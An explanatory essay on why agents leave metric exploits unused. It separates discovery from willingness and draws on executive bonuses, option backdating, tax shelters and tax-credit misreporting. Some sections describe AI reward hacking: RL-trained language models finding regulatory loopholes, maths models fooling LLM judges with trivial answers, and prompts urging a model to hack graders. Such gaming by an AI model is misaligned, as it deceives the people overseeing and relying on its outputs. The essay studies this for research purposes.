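# Limited ingenuity as a restraint on metric gaming, and what strong optimization does to it

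## Why metrics are gamed less than they could be

A metric is a measured quantity that someone uses to pay, score or train an agent. It stands in for something the designer wants but cannot easily measure. A school board that wants educated children counts test scores, and shareholders who want a well-run company look at its earnings. Metrics are useful because they usually rise and fall with what the designer wants. An exploit is a way for the agent to raise the metric without delivering what the designer wanted, and gaming is the use of an exploit. AI researchers also call gaming "specification gaming" or "reward hacking".

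People who work under metrics leave many exploits unused. The usual explanation is that they are unwilling to cheat, but another is that they think of few ways to do it.

### An executive's bonus

Company boards often pay the chief executive a bonus for reaching a target for earnings per share (EPS), which is the company's net income divided by the number of shares investors hold. They assume that more profit per share means a better business. But a company can also raise EPS by reducing the number of shares, which can earn the executive the bonus without improving the business. A company that earns $100 million and has 100 million shares has an EPS of $1.00. If it uses spare cash to buy back 10 million shares, the same profit gives an EPS of $1.11. Even if profit fell by 5%, EPS would still rise to about $1.06.

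Xerox's 2014 figures look much like this. According to a Reuters review of corporate filings, the company's revenue, net income and research spending all fell that year while its earnings-per-share target stayed at $1.12, and managers hit it exactly after $1.1 billion of share buybacks. Half of the chief executive's annual bonus target depended on earnings per share.

One company's example proves little about motive, since managers buy back shares for many reasons. Cheng, Harford and Zhang (2015), in *Bonus-Driven Repurchases*, looked for the pattern in more than 1,000 firms over up to 15 years. A company was more likely to buy back shares when its chief executive's bonus depended directly on EPS, and the effect was especially strong when EPS was just below the bonus threshold. These companies' shares did not later earn unusually high returns, which they might have done if managers had bought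 them because they were underpriced.

Researchers disagree about how much of this is gaming. *Stock Repurchases and Executive Compensation Contract Design*, by Young and Yang (2011), reports the same link between EPS targets and buybacks but finds net benefits to shareholders, including larger total payouts. Guest, Kothari and Venkat analysed thousands of American buybacks from 1988 to 2020 and found no widespread evidence of manipulation, according to *Stock Buybacks on Trial*, a report by the Center On Executive Compensation. The Center lobbies on executive pay, so it is not a neutral source. Probably some EPS-driven buybacks are gaming and many are not.

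Managers know that buybacks can raise EPS. An earlier draft of *Bonus-Driven Repurchases* cites a 2005 survey in which managers named improving EPS more often than any other reason for repurchasing shares. Ignorance therefore doesn't explain why a company with an EPS target would leave this exploit unused, though other exploits are far less well known.

### What holds people back

Norms restrain some executives, who think that gaming a bonus plan is wrong or at least beneath them. Others worry about their reputation with the board, investors and future employers. Legal liability matters when an exploit could amount to fraud, because a manager can lose far more in court than the bonus was worth. Many managers also lack the opportunity. The head of a division, for example, cannot order a share buyback, even if it would raise her bonus.

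Limited search also restrains gaming, because people consider few strategies and most exploits never come to mind. The idea draws on Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), which objected to economists' picture of a chooser who knows every option and computes the best one. Simon saw no evidence that people do this, or could do it, in any complex choice. In his model, people consider only some of the options open to them. They often go through these one at a time and take the first that clears their "aspiration level", the line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory. A man who is selling his house and would be content with $15,000 takes the first offer that reaches it, without waiting to learn what the best offer would have been. This can save an enormous amount of effort. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game allows about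 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations, and when he tried his procedure on two such positions he had to examine fewer than 100. Economists now call this satisficing, and Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon* explains that people do it because information about alternatives is costly. The better-known label, bounded rationality, is absent from the 1955 paper and first appeared in 1957, as Competition Policy International points out. Simon was writing about choice in general, not cheating, but his account also applies to exploits. An executive who never thinks of backdating a stock option won't do it, even if she has no scruples about it, and if ordinary work gets her to the target she has no reason to keep looking.

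In Simon's model, the set of options a person considers narrows when satisfactory ones are easy to find and widens when they are hard to find, unless the person lowers their aspiration level instead. Limited search should therefore restrain people least when a target is hard to reach and they won't give up on it. The extra buybacks just under the bonus threshold would fit that prediction, but they would fit equally well if people were simply using buybacks where a buyback can earn the bonus.

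The thesis is that much of the compliance observed under a metric occurs because people haven't thought of a way to exploit it, so it is weak evidence of what the same people would do if someone showed them one.

Whether an agent games a metric depends on discovery and willingness. Discovery is learning that an exploit exists, whether by thinking of it, stumbling on it or hearing of it from someone else. Willingness is the chance that an agent uses an exploit it knows of. Suppose two sales managers each have ten years of accurate figures. One realized in her first month that she could book January's orders in December, and decided against it. The other never had the idea. Their records are identical, but an auditor who takes both as proof of good character is justified only about the first manager. If the second manager learned of the trick, nobody, including him, knows whether he would use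 it.

He may well decline. The thesis does not require that most people would cheat if they knew how, only that a record from years of ignorance can't show whether they would. This matters beyond auditing because the ignorance ends easily, whether through one conversation or a machine that searches harder than the manager did.

### Schneier's argument

In *The Coming AI Hackers* (Belfer Center, 2021), computer-security expert Bruce Schneier argues that AI will remove the restraint of limited ingenuity on a large scale. By a "hack" he means something that a system allows but that its designers neither intended nor anticipated. This includes tax loopholes as well as computer break-ins, and is similar to an exploit of a metric.

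Schneier compares law to software. A tax code takes in financial information and produces an amount of tax, and like any complex code it has bugs, some of which taxpayers can exploit. In the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", for example, a company shifts profits to low-tax countries through Irish and Dutch subsidiaries. The trick depends on how several countries' tax laws interact, so someone reading any one of them could easily miss it. Until now only people have looked for such loopholes, and for them the search takes "expertise, time, creativity, and luck". He argues that AI systems will consider more solutions than people do, and more types of solution. Governments will struggle to keep up because their defences "reflect human speed, scale, and scope" (Schneier, 2021, *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*). In Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's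 Mythos AI?*, he adds that a software company can fix a flaw in days, while a country generally needs years to amend its tax code.

Schneier treats two restraints as one here, though either could weaken without the other. He expects AI systems to search more widely than people, which would increase discovery. He also expects them to lack the sense of context and norms that lets a person recognise a cheat, so nothing like scruple would limit their willingness to use one.

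In 2021, the Belfer Center essay's evidence was a set of real cases in which AI systems found unintended solutions, nearly all of them in games and simulations. A simulated footballer kicked the ball out of bounds so that the goalkeeper had to leave the goal to throw it in. A robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded for not touching its bumper sensors, learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors on the back. The much-cited boat that circled for points instead of finishing its race also comes from a video game, CoastRunners. Schneier acknowledges this limitation and explains that such a system needs formal rules, an explicit goal and feedback on how well it is doing. Games supply all three, but tax law supplies them only in part. Its ambiguity is hard to translate into code, which he considers a defence for the near term.

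Schneier marks his claims about taxes and finance as conjecture. He calls it "my guess" that an AI with all the world's financial data would produce novel hacks, and says "we have no idea" how many tax loopholes it would find. Even for computer code, he wrote in the Belfer Center's *Exploring a World of AI Hackers* that AI systems could find vulnerabilities but were "still not very good at it". They have since improved, in line with his argument, and in a more recent post on his blog, Schneier on Security, he describes them as very good at it and largely autonomous.

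Schneier also argues for the premise that people miss loopholes without estimating how many they have missed. He observes in *Hacking the Tax Code*, on Schneier on Security, that thousands of tax attorneys and accountants already examine every line of the code for a living. A wealthy taxpayer can hire them to search widely, so the limits of human search must restrain him much less than they restrain someone who fills in the form alone.

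Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) have since tested the tax case in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*. They wrote up 36 known American tax-minimization strategies, each of which took an expert at least nine hours, and asked large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) to check, complete and invent such schemes. They found the models "generally mediocre but with occasional flashes of brilliance", and particularly weak at checking. When the researchers replaced a step in each strategy so that it no longer worked, three leading models still called between 12 and 20 of the 36 potentially viable, where an expert would have accepted none. Yet one model, OpenAI's o1-preview, produced a strategy that the researchers believe to be new, though they concede in an article excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026) that it is "probably a loser in court".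 So by 2025 a language model could discover a tax strategy, unreliably, but was not very good at judging whether it would work. Newer models may do better at both.

### Search by training

In that experiment, people asked for tax strategies. Schneier worries more about hacks that nobody requested, and for those, how developers train the systems matters most.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a loop of sampling, scoring and reinforcing. The system being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The policy produces a batch of attempts at a task, which vary because it acts by chance. A scorer gives each attempt a number. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more probable and those that scored badly less probable, and the loop repeats, often thousands of times. Optimization pressure is how many strategies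 the loop tries and how strongly it selects the best-scoring ones. The designer's purpose affects training only through the score, so the algorithm reinforces a high-scoring exploit just as it would a genuine solution, but only if the exploit appears among the attempts.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, ran this loop on rule systems of the sort Schneier had in mind. They built 72 simulated settings: 32 reconstruct real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes, 20 contain planted loopholes, and 20 move those planted loopholes into invented worlds. The policy, a mid-sized open language model, received the text of the rules and a description of how the simulation would score outcomes. Nobody told it to look for loopholes. It wrote plans, and a second language model worked out their consequences and scored them.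 After each round, the researchers patched every loophole the policy had used, which pushed it to find others. In the settings based on real regulations, it rediscovered 61.25% of the loopholes that institutions had later closed.

This result supports Schneier less strongly than it seems to, because the same model without the training covered 53.75% of the historical loopholes when the researchers sampled an equal number of plans from it in a single pass. Most of the discovery therefore came from the number of tries and from what the model already contained, and RL added seven or eight points. In the invented worlds, RL did worse than plain sampling, at 52.1% against 60.6%. Some of the rediscovery could also be recall, since the historical loopholes came from news reports, forums and policy documents that the model may well have read. However, when Liu and colleagues extended training from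 10 rounds to 100 in five of the settings, new loopholes kept accumulating to the end. They treat the results as evidence for a mechanism and not as a measure of damage in the real world, which lacks the simulator's tidy scores.

It is therefore still unclear whether the thesis is true of people. If it is, a clean record is weak evidence of what someone would do if they knew of an exploit. It is also unclear which restraint fails first when RL searches for high scores. The search may uncover exploits before training erodes the model's unwillingness to use them, or training may explore so narrowly that the model becomes willing while most exploits remain undiscovered.

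## A simple model of discovery and willingness

Suppose a sales manager has a quarterly target and thinks over *n* ways of reaching it. Nearly all of them are ordinary work, such as calling old customers, but a small share, *e*, are exploits. If his ideas come to him at random and independently, the chance that any one of them is honest is 1 − *e*, and the chance that all *n* are honest is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. He therefore discovers at least one exploit with probability

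1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose one strategy in 10,000 is an exploit. A manager who considers 100 strategies has about a 1% chance of discovering one. At 1,000 strategies the chance is 9.5%, at 10,000 it is 63%, and at 100,000 it is over 99.99%. His scruples don't affect these chances. A flawed bonus plan can therefore be nearly safe with a manager who considers 100 strategies, even though a machine that tries 100,000 would almost certainly find an exploit.

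The model is illustrative, and nobody has counted the exploits open to a sales manager, but its numbers are plausible for AI training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on maths problems and used other language models as judges. Such judges sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as a single opening brace. Before training, 19 of the model's 174,760 answers, or about one in 9,200, belonged to one of 14 known families of such answers. A single training run then drew 76,800 answers, enough to make discovery almost certain according to the formula, and the researchers found five such answers in one run they checked. The language model still didn't learn to exploit the judge, because training reinforces an exploit enough to be learned only if the judge rewards it often enough. Lyu and colleagues call the rate at which the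 judge rewards an exploit its exposure.

### Two kinds of willingness

Some people might never use an exploit, whatever they found, while others would use any. If a fixed share *w* of agents would ever game, the probability of gaming is

*w*(1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>)

The rate of gaming rises with search and then levels off at *w*. If 5% of managers are willing to game the metric, more ingenuity cannot raise the rate above 5%.

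But people may also judge exploits case by case. An accountant who would never forge an invoice may see little wrong with putting off a repair until the new year. If each exploit is separately acceptable to an agent with chance *w*, then each strategy it considers has a chance *ew* of being an exploit that it would use, and the probability of gaming is

1 − (1 − *ew*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The gaming rate approaches 100% as the agent searches more strategies. With *w* at 5% and 100,000 strategies, it reaches about 39%. An agent that searches this widely finds ten exploits on average, so it has ten chances to find one it can excuse.

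| Strategies considered | Chance of discovering an exploit | Gaming if a fixed 5% of agents would game | Gaming if each exploit is acceptable with chance 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.48% | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 5.0% | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 5.0% | 99% |

When staff search up to about 1,000 strategies, the two kinds of willingness give almost the same rate of gaming. An employer whose staff search this narrowly can't tell which kind of willingness the staff have, and the difference doesn't matter in practice until someone starts searching harder.

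Most people are probably a mixture. For language models, the simulated rule systems of Liu and colleagues provide some evidence of the case-by-case kind. Models often refused when asked outright for loopholes, but almost never when the researchers sampled many plans or trained with RL, even though the plans still used loopholes. Wording also mattered, as models refused far more often when planted loopholes were written in realistic institutional language than when matching loopholes were set in invented worlds. When the model was later asked to review the loopholes that training had found, it flagged only a minority as exploitative. These results look more like a filter that most exploits pass through, often because the model doesn't classify them as exploits, than like a fixed share of models that always refuse.

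### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas assume independent draws and a fixed *e*, and neither assumption holds for people. Ideas come in clusters, so a manager who thinks of a thousand variations on a discount campaign has searched much less than he would have with a thousand independent draws, and he may be no nearer to an exploit than when he started. The share of exploits, *e*, is far higher among a tax lawyer's ideas than among an ordinary taxpayer's, and it falls whenever a designer closes a loophole.

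The case-by-case formula also requires many different exploits. If only three exist and each has a 5% chance of being acceptable, even an endless search produces gaming only 14% of the time.

People also don't fix *n* in advance. In Simon's account, they stop at the first satisfactory option. Suppose one strategy in 100 reaches the target honestly, and one in 10,000 is an exploit that also reaches it. A manager with no scruples who takes the first strategy that works will end up with the exploit about one time in 101, however long he is prepared to search. If the target becomes so hard that only one honest strategy in 10,000 reaches it, he will end up with the exploit half the time, even though neither his character nor the number of exploits has changed.

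### What a low gaming rate can't show

Two offices could each have 1% of staff gaming the bonus plan for different reasons. In the first, everyone would use any exploit they knew of, but each person considers only 100 strategies, and only 1% find an exploit. In the second, everyone considers 100,000 strategies and knows of several exploits, but only 1% would ever use one. Even many years of records would not distinguish the two offices, because the records show only the rate of gaming, which depends on the product of discovery and willingness.

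An auditor could tell the two offices apart by telling the staff about an exploit. Discovery then rises to 100% in both. Gaming rises from 1% to 100% in the office where few people had thought of the exploit, and stays at 1% in the office where everyone already knew about it.

She could instead widen the search, for example by giving people more time or a consultant. If everyone considers ten times as many strategies, gaming rises from 1% to about 9.5% in the unscrupulous office and stays at 1% in the scrupulous one. But this test works only if a fixed share of people are willing to game the metric. Suppose the people in the scrupulous office judge case by case and find one exploit in a thousand acceptable. Their gaming also rises from 1% to about 9.5%, because a low *w* and a high *n* can cancel out in the case-by-case formula. So if gaming stays flat when the search widens, willingness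 is holding it down, but if gaming rises, the limit could have been either discovery or case-by-case willingness. Telling people about one particular exploit still distinguishes the offices, because almost everyone in the case-by-case office turns it down.

Telling a model about hacks has its own weakness, because the description can sound like permission or a warning. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) deals with this by describing reward hacks to a language model in five prompts that vary only the attitude towards them. One version asks the model to hack at every opportunity because this will help the developers. Another says that passing the grading script is all that matters. A neutral version describes the hacks as things that models have done during RL. The remaining two forbid them, and one of these adds that only dangerously misaligned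 AIs would behave this way. Since every version describes the hacks to the model, differences in its behaviour reflect willingness.

An experimenter can also do the reverse and remove scruples. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) hired people to undermine parts of a scoring model and measured how strongly their manipulation responded to payment. Someone hired to game a score has little reason to feel guilty about it, so participants should differ mostly in skill and effort.

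### Discovery in economic theory

Economists have studied gaming for decades, mostly with models in which nobody has to discover how to game a measure. The standard reference is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In its model, an agent chooses how much effort to put into each of several activities. The employer can't observe that effort, so pay depends on imperfect measures of the results. The agent picks the combination that leaves her best off, weighing pay against effort and risk.

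Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example is a teacher whose pupils' test scores capture basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. If she finds an hour of teaching either equally demanding, any bonus for test scores gives her a reason to shift time from curiosity and creative thinking to basic skills. The best contract may then be a flat salary. She would still teach under that contract, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without incentive pay and are willing to divide it as the employer prefers. They prove a similar result for a building contractor whose courtesy and care nobody can measure. These results help explain why incentive pay is rarer than simpler theories predict.

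Gaming fits easily into this framework. Holmstrom and Milgrom include manipulating accounting figures among the activities that can affect a performance measure, and they say an employer should weigh the resources this wastes against the honest work that incentives produce. But the agent makes a "one-time choice" among activities she already knows about. Her attention is limited, and she uses it only to carry out activities, never to think of new ones. In the terms used here, discovery is always 100%, so if she doesn't game, it must be because the drawbacks for her outweigh the reward.

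The standard model's assumption that an agent already knows all her options is a harmless simplification for obvious exploits. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. Her colleagues presumably knew that they could do the same. The assumption fits less well for a tax scheme that relies on the laws of three countries. If someone describes an exploit to an agent without changing her pay or the penalties, the standard model predicts no change in her behaviour, because she already knew of the option. The discovery model predicts more gaming wherever ignorance was the restraint.

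Some economists have since relaxed the assumption. Von Thadden and Zhao (2012), in *Incentives for Unaware Agents*, let the agent be unaware of some of the actions open to her, so the employer must decide whether to write a complete contract or leave her unaware. As *Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions* (2024) summarises, informing her may lead to a better action, but the employer then has to pay for incentives that steer her among more options. Von Thadden and Zhao's later *Multi-task agency with unawareness* (2014) extends the idea to several tasks, with separate parameters for how much the agent is unaware of and how much this affects her. Here the contract itself can inform the agent, which complicates the usual remedy of banning an abuse, since anyone who reads a rule against a loophole learns that the loophole exists.

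Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, come closer to the discovery model from another direction, by letting agents differ in how well they game. Each agent has a "natural action", which is what she would do if nobody were judging her, and a "gaming ability", which sets how costly it is for her to go beyond it. Their follow-up, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), uses a simple version in which an agent's observed score is her natural action plus her gaming ability multiplied by the weight that the designer puts on the score. (A further constant, for how easy the data are to manipulate, can be set to one.)

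Two websites compete for a search ranking. One has a natural quality of 5 and a gaming ability of 1, and the other has 4 and 3. When gaming ability has a weight of 0.25, they score 5.25 and 4.75, and the better site comes first. At a weight of 1, they score 6 and 7, and the order reverses. Raising the stakes makes the score more informative about gaming ability and less informative about quality, which is the main result of *Muddled Information*.

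The follow-up concludes that a designer should commit to relying on the data less than seems right. In one worked case, a designer who estimates the weight from ungamed data would choose 1. Agents respond by gaming, the designer re-estimates, and the weight eventually settles at about 0.68, but the most accurate weight is about 0.59. Going slightly below 0.68 has almost no direct effect on accuracy, because 0.68 is already the best weight for the data at that level of gaming, and small changes around an optimum make little difference. The lower weight also leads agents to game less, which improves the data.

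Gaming ability is not the same as discovery, however. In the search example it can stand for a site owner's skill at manipulating rankings, her interest in doing so or her resources, and Frankel and Kartik's slides (2020) add "willingness to cheat". The model can combine these because halving an agent's cost of gaming inflates her score by the same amount as doubling how much she wants the reward. The difference is irrelevant to a designer who only wants to recover the natural action, but it matters to anyone who wants to predict what happens when an exploit becomes public, because publicity gives people skill they lacked without necessarily making them less scrupulous.

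The prediction about stakes has not always held up either. *Stakes and Signals*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, compares similar Brazilian students who took the same test either as a low-stakes school assessment or for admission to top universities. The gap between rich and poor students widened when the stakes were high, which is consistent with wealthier students paying for preparation, but the scores predicted college performance better. Frankel and Kartik allow for this, since their result can reverse if the designer also values what they call gaming ability. Skill at preparing for tests may be useful at university, in which case much of the preparation was not gaming.

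### Failing first

Optimization pressure can act on both factors. Trying more strategies raises *n*, and with it discovery. In a system under training, stronger selection of the best-scoring strategies amounts to a rise in willingness. (Quantilization, which chooses at random among the better options instead of taking the best, is one proposal for keeping this pressure down.)

A restraint fails first if the rise in its factor accounts for the first increase in gaming as optimization pressure grows. Suppose an agent starts with a 1% chance of discovering an exploit and a 50% chance of using it once discovered, so that it games 0.5% of the time. If more pressure raises discovery to 10% and leaves willingness unchanged, gaming rises to 5%, and limited search has failed first. Suppose another agent starts with an 80% chance of discovery and a 1% chance of use. If pressure raises these to 85%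 and 10%, gaming rises from 0.8% to 8.5%, and almost all of the increase comes from willingness. When both factors rise substantially, the restraint whose factor rises by the larger proportion has weakened more. For example, if discovery quadruples and willingness doubles, gaming rises eightfold, and limited search has weakened more.

The answer depends on the agent's initial levels of discovery and willingness. A language model whose training data describes an exploit may start with discovery close to 100%, in which case only willingness can rise much.

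Suppose an agent decides case by case whether to use an exploit and accepts one in 20 of those it finds. It games the metric about 5% of the time when it considers 10,000 strategies and 39% of the time when it considers 100,000. The increase comes from the wider search, which finds more exploits, and the agent still turns down 19 out of 20. An observer would be likely to misread the increase as a loss of scruples, when limited search had been restraining the agent and no longer does so as well.

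## What people do when they learn of an exploit

Some exploits have spread from company to company through contacts that leave a record, such as shared directors, auditors and lawyers. Researchers can study these records instead of running an experiment, since they can hardly tell the executives of several thousand companies about an exploit and see who uses it. If ignorance was holding executives back, those with a contact who knew about an exploit should have been more likely to start using it.

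### Backdated stock options

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price. Boards usually set it at the market price on the day they grant the option, so the executive gains only if the shares rise after that. The metric is the rise in the share price, which stands in for good management. American rules in the 1990s made these "at-the-money" options especially attractive, because companies didn't have to report them as an expense and a 1994 tax provision made salaries above $1 million more expensive.

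Companies often reported an option grant several weeks after making it, so an executive could pick a day in between when the shares had been cheaper and report that as the grant date. *How Misconduct Spreads* (Mohliver, 2018) illustrates the gain with an executive who receives 100 options when the shares trade at $100. If the shares later reach $150, she makes $5,000. If the paperwork gives an earlier date, when the shares traded at $90, she makes $6,000. The extra $1,000 comes from the rise from $90 to $100, which her options were never meant to reward. A strike price of $90 was legal as long as the company disclosed the discount, recorded it as an expense and treated it as taxable pay, but backdating concealed the discount.

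Mohliver cites an estimate that 29% of American public companies had backdated options by late 2005. Hardly anyone outside those companies knew at the time. In March 2006 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that six large companies had granted options at improbably lucky times. By the end of 2007, 141 companies had come under investigation.

Stock-option backdating is a good case for testing the effect of limited search because it was secret and took some ingenuity. *How Auditors Helped Spread Stock-Option Backdating* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) points out that most of the executives who did it did not know accounting rules well. It also required falsifying several formal documents.

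### How the practice spread

Bizjak, Lemmon and Whitby (2009), in *Option Backdating and Board Interlocks*, asked how backdating had spread to so many firms in so many industries. Since companies kept it quiet, they thought it unlikely that each had invented it independently. They suspected that directors had spread it, because directors often sit on several boards and decide the size and timing of option grants.

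The researchers couldn't observe false dates directly, so they inferred them from share prices. They counted a stock option grant as backdated if the company's shares did much worse just before it and much better just after it than around randomly chosen trading days. Some of these grants were probably honest luck, or came just before good news that the company had held back. A firm was more likely to begin backdating if one of its directors also sat on the board of a firm that had already done so. The increase was about one-third of the average firm's probability, or about two percentage points if that average were 6%.

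That is a substantial effect, but incentives also mattered. Firms were more likely to begin if the chief executive held a lot of stock and options, if the directors were receiving options at the same time, or if the share price was volatile, which makes a well-chosen date worth more.

Later studies dispute the role of shared directors. *The Spatial Diffusion of an Invisible Corporate Practice* reports that backdating did not spread through them. Firms picked it up from other firms nearby, and only where local companies had many directors in common, which suggests that it spread by conversation among a local business elite. Dechow and Tan (2017), in *How Do Accounting Practices Spread?*, also found no effect of shared directors once they compared similar companies. However, they counted a company as backdating only if it later restated its earnings because of backdating. A restatement is stronger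 evidence than a lucky grant date, but requiring one left them with just 65 backdating companies in their data on directors, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

Mohliver looked at auditors, who see their clients' confidential accounts and could carry an idea from one client to another. His data covered 56,761 option grants by 5,616 companies before backdating was exposed in 2006, and he treated a grant as probably backdated if its date had the lowest share price in the reporting window. Until mid-2002, companies were more likely to backdate if other clients of the same local audit office did. Backdating by clients of the same firm's offices in other cities made no difference. This again looks like word of mouth, since auditors had good reason to keep such advice out of official channels.

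So it is unclear whether directors, neighbours or professional advisers mattered most. But these studies all found that companies with particular local contacts were more likely to backdate, even after allowing for characteristics such as size and industry. That would be surprising if most executives had already known about backdating and were simply deciding whether to do it, but much less so if most had never thought of it.

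### The idea and the permission

Dechow and Tan offer a different reading. They think that contact with other backdaters changed what executives considered acceptable.

Dechow and Tan matched companies with their outside law firms using the legal opinions that American companies must file when they register new shares for an employee pay plan. Each opinion states that the shares are legal. The sample covered 13,912 company-years (one company in one year) between 1997 and 2006. The odds of backdating were 53% to 88% higher when a company's law firm had another client that backdated. For a company with a 3% chance of backdating, this would raise the chance to roughly 4.5% to 5.5%. The raw gap was wider, with backdating in 6.1% of company-years with such a link and 1.9% of those without, but much of it arose because the linked companies were larger and more often in technology and in California.

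A company that already wanted to backdate might have chosen a law firm willing to help, rather than learning the practice from its lawyers. Dechow and Tan checked for this by examining companies that had just changed law firms, and found no sign that changing firms was associated with backdating.

In their account, an executive who hears from her lawyer that other companies backdate becomes "desensitized" to its inappropriateness. She reasons that experts are usually right and that if many companies do something, it is probably acceptable. In the discovery model, contact then makes people more willing to use an exploit, as well as more likely to discover it.

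The law-firm data can't separate these effects, because a link to a well-informed lawyer would raise the odds of backdating whether he supplied the idea, the reassurance or both. The two readings are partly compatible. Dechow and Tan also believe that executives learned of backdating from their lawyers, and an executive must hear of a practice before she can become desensitized to it. It remains unclear how many executives would have backdated if they had heard of it from someone who disapproved.

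The figures for individual law firms are weak evidence of how many executives declined. Among the 23 largest firms, the share of clients that later restated their earnings for backdating ranged from zero to about 14%. If the lawyers at the top of that range told all their clients about backdating, most clients must have declined. But we don't know how many they told, and restatements miss some of the backdating. Dechow and Tan looked for the missing cases by counting "lucky" grants, those priced at one of the two lowest share prices in the 21 trading days around the grant. Among large law firms' clients that did not restate, grants were lucky in 19.9% of company-years if the law firm had many known backdaters and in 15.3% if it had few. Chance alone would produce about 12%.

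Auditors better show the difference between knowing about an exploit and thinking it is allowed, because at one point their attitude changed while their knowledge did not. In July 2002, after a string of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act did not mention backdating, but it tightened financial reporting and required companies to report option grants within two days. Mohliver estimates that before the act, when the average rate of backdating was about 7.5%, a company was 4.2 percentage points more likely to backdate a grant if all the other clients of its local audit office were doing so than if none were. After the act, it was about 3 points less likely, and auditors with many backdating clients now seemed to be stopping the practice.

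These auditors still knew how backdating worked. If the reversal is real, an adviser who knows about an exploit can encourage or discourage it, and the client receives the adviser's judgement along with the information. This supports Dechow and Tan only weakly, because the reversal was only marginally significant and the two-day rule left companies much less time to find a favourable date, which made backdating less useful as well as less respectable. In the same period, backdating continued to spread between neighbouring companies.

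Another event in 2002 suggests that knowledge of the technique mattered. The audit firm Arthur Andersen lost its licence, and its clients had to find new auditors quickly. Mohliver followed 476 of them. Companies that had come from an Andersen office with many backdating clients were more likely to backdate afterwards, even when their new auditor had few such clients and even allowing for whether the company had backdated before. The companies may have kept what they learned about the technique at the old office. However, they may also have kept a relaxed attitude to it, and they could have differed in ways that the data don't capture.

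Mohliver also interviewed 17 managers and auditors who had worked through the period. All knew colleagues who had benefited from backdating or recommended it, though none admitted direct involvement. A senior executive at one of the largest accounting firms recalled that by 2002 backdating was "pretty much standard practice". These accounts fit Mohliver's view that companies, auditors and regulators had not yet decided what to think of backdating when most of it took place, although people looking back on a scandal have an obvious reason to say that nobody thought it was wrong.

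After newspapers explained backdating to executives across the country in 2006, the practice virtually stopped. The discovery model alone would predict the opposite, since more executives now knew how to do it. But the news also brought investigators, lawsuits and an official ruling that backdating was illegal. Public exposure doesn't always have this effect. According to the American Accounting Association, a study of thousands of firms by Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal found that after one company publicly corrected its earnings, others in its industry or city began to misstate theirs. Publicity is therefore poor evidence of what staff would do if an auditor quietly told them about an exploit, because it usually changes people's view of the risks as well.

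### A shelter with salesmen

Companies can also insure the lives of their employees and collect the payout, an arrangement called corporate-owned life insurance. In the 1980s and 1990s, some used it as a tax shelter by borrowing against the policies and deducting the interest from their taxable income, while the value of the policies grew untaxed.

Brown (2011), in *The Spread of Aggressive Corporate Tax Reporting*, found that companies were more likely to adopt the shelter if they shared a director with an earlier adopter. She found only weak evidence that it spread between neighbouring companies, and no evidence that adoption was concentrated in particular industries or among the clients of particular audit firms.

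This resembles the backdating result, but here the shared director probably mattered less as a source of the idea, because accountants, lawyers and other promoters made money by selling tax shelters to companies. A finance director who had already heard a sales pitch might still have wanted to hear from a colleague that a respectable company had bought the shelter and had no trouble.

Some companies also seem reluctant to use an exploit. In Brown's 2008 doctoral thesis, which has the same title, companies that were more visible to the capital markets were less likely to adopt the shelter. She takes this to mean that their managers feared for their reputation. Companies whose accounts already showed signs of aggressive reporting were more likely to adopt it. These results fit the expectation that when promoters search for shelters, companies should differ mainly in their willingness to use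 them.

### Tax credits and moving house

The best evidence for separating the effect of knowledge from that of local custom comes from much poorer people. The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), an American cash benefit for working families, paid $57.7 billion to 25.9 million tax filers in 2009. The credit rises with a family's earnings, then levels off and eventually falls. For a single parent of two, in 2010 prices, it added 40 cents to every dollar earned, up to a maximum of $5,036 at earnings of about $12,590.

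Self-employed people can exploit this schedule by reporting more income than they earned. A cleaner with two children who earned $9,000 was entitled to a credit of $3,600. If she claimed to have earned $12,590, she would receive another $1,436, less the self-employment tax on the income she had invented. She needs no special knowledge to think of lying to the tax office, but to profit from this lie she has to know how the credit changes with income.

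Few people learn of an exploit. Chetty, Friedman and Saez (2012), in *Using Differences in Knowledge Across Neighborhoods*, cite interviews with 42 families about the Earned Income Tax Credit. 90% of the families had heard of the credit, but only two knew that they had to earn a certain amount to get the most from it.

Chetty and colleagues used tax records from 1996 to 2009, covering more than 75 million people, to find self-employed claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) who reported exactly the income that maximized their refund. These claimants made up 7.4% of all EITC claimants in Chicago but only 0.6% in Rapid City, South Dakota. Tax audits indicate that most of them were misreporting their income. Nationally, the practice almost tripled over the period, although the credit's rules barely changed.

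Their model treats a city's rate as the share of people who know the schedule multiplied by the share who would misreport, which matches the discovery model with a fixed share of willing agents. Chicago's rate might therefore be higher than Rapid City's because more of its claimants know the schedule or because more of them would misreport.

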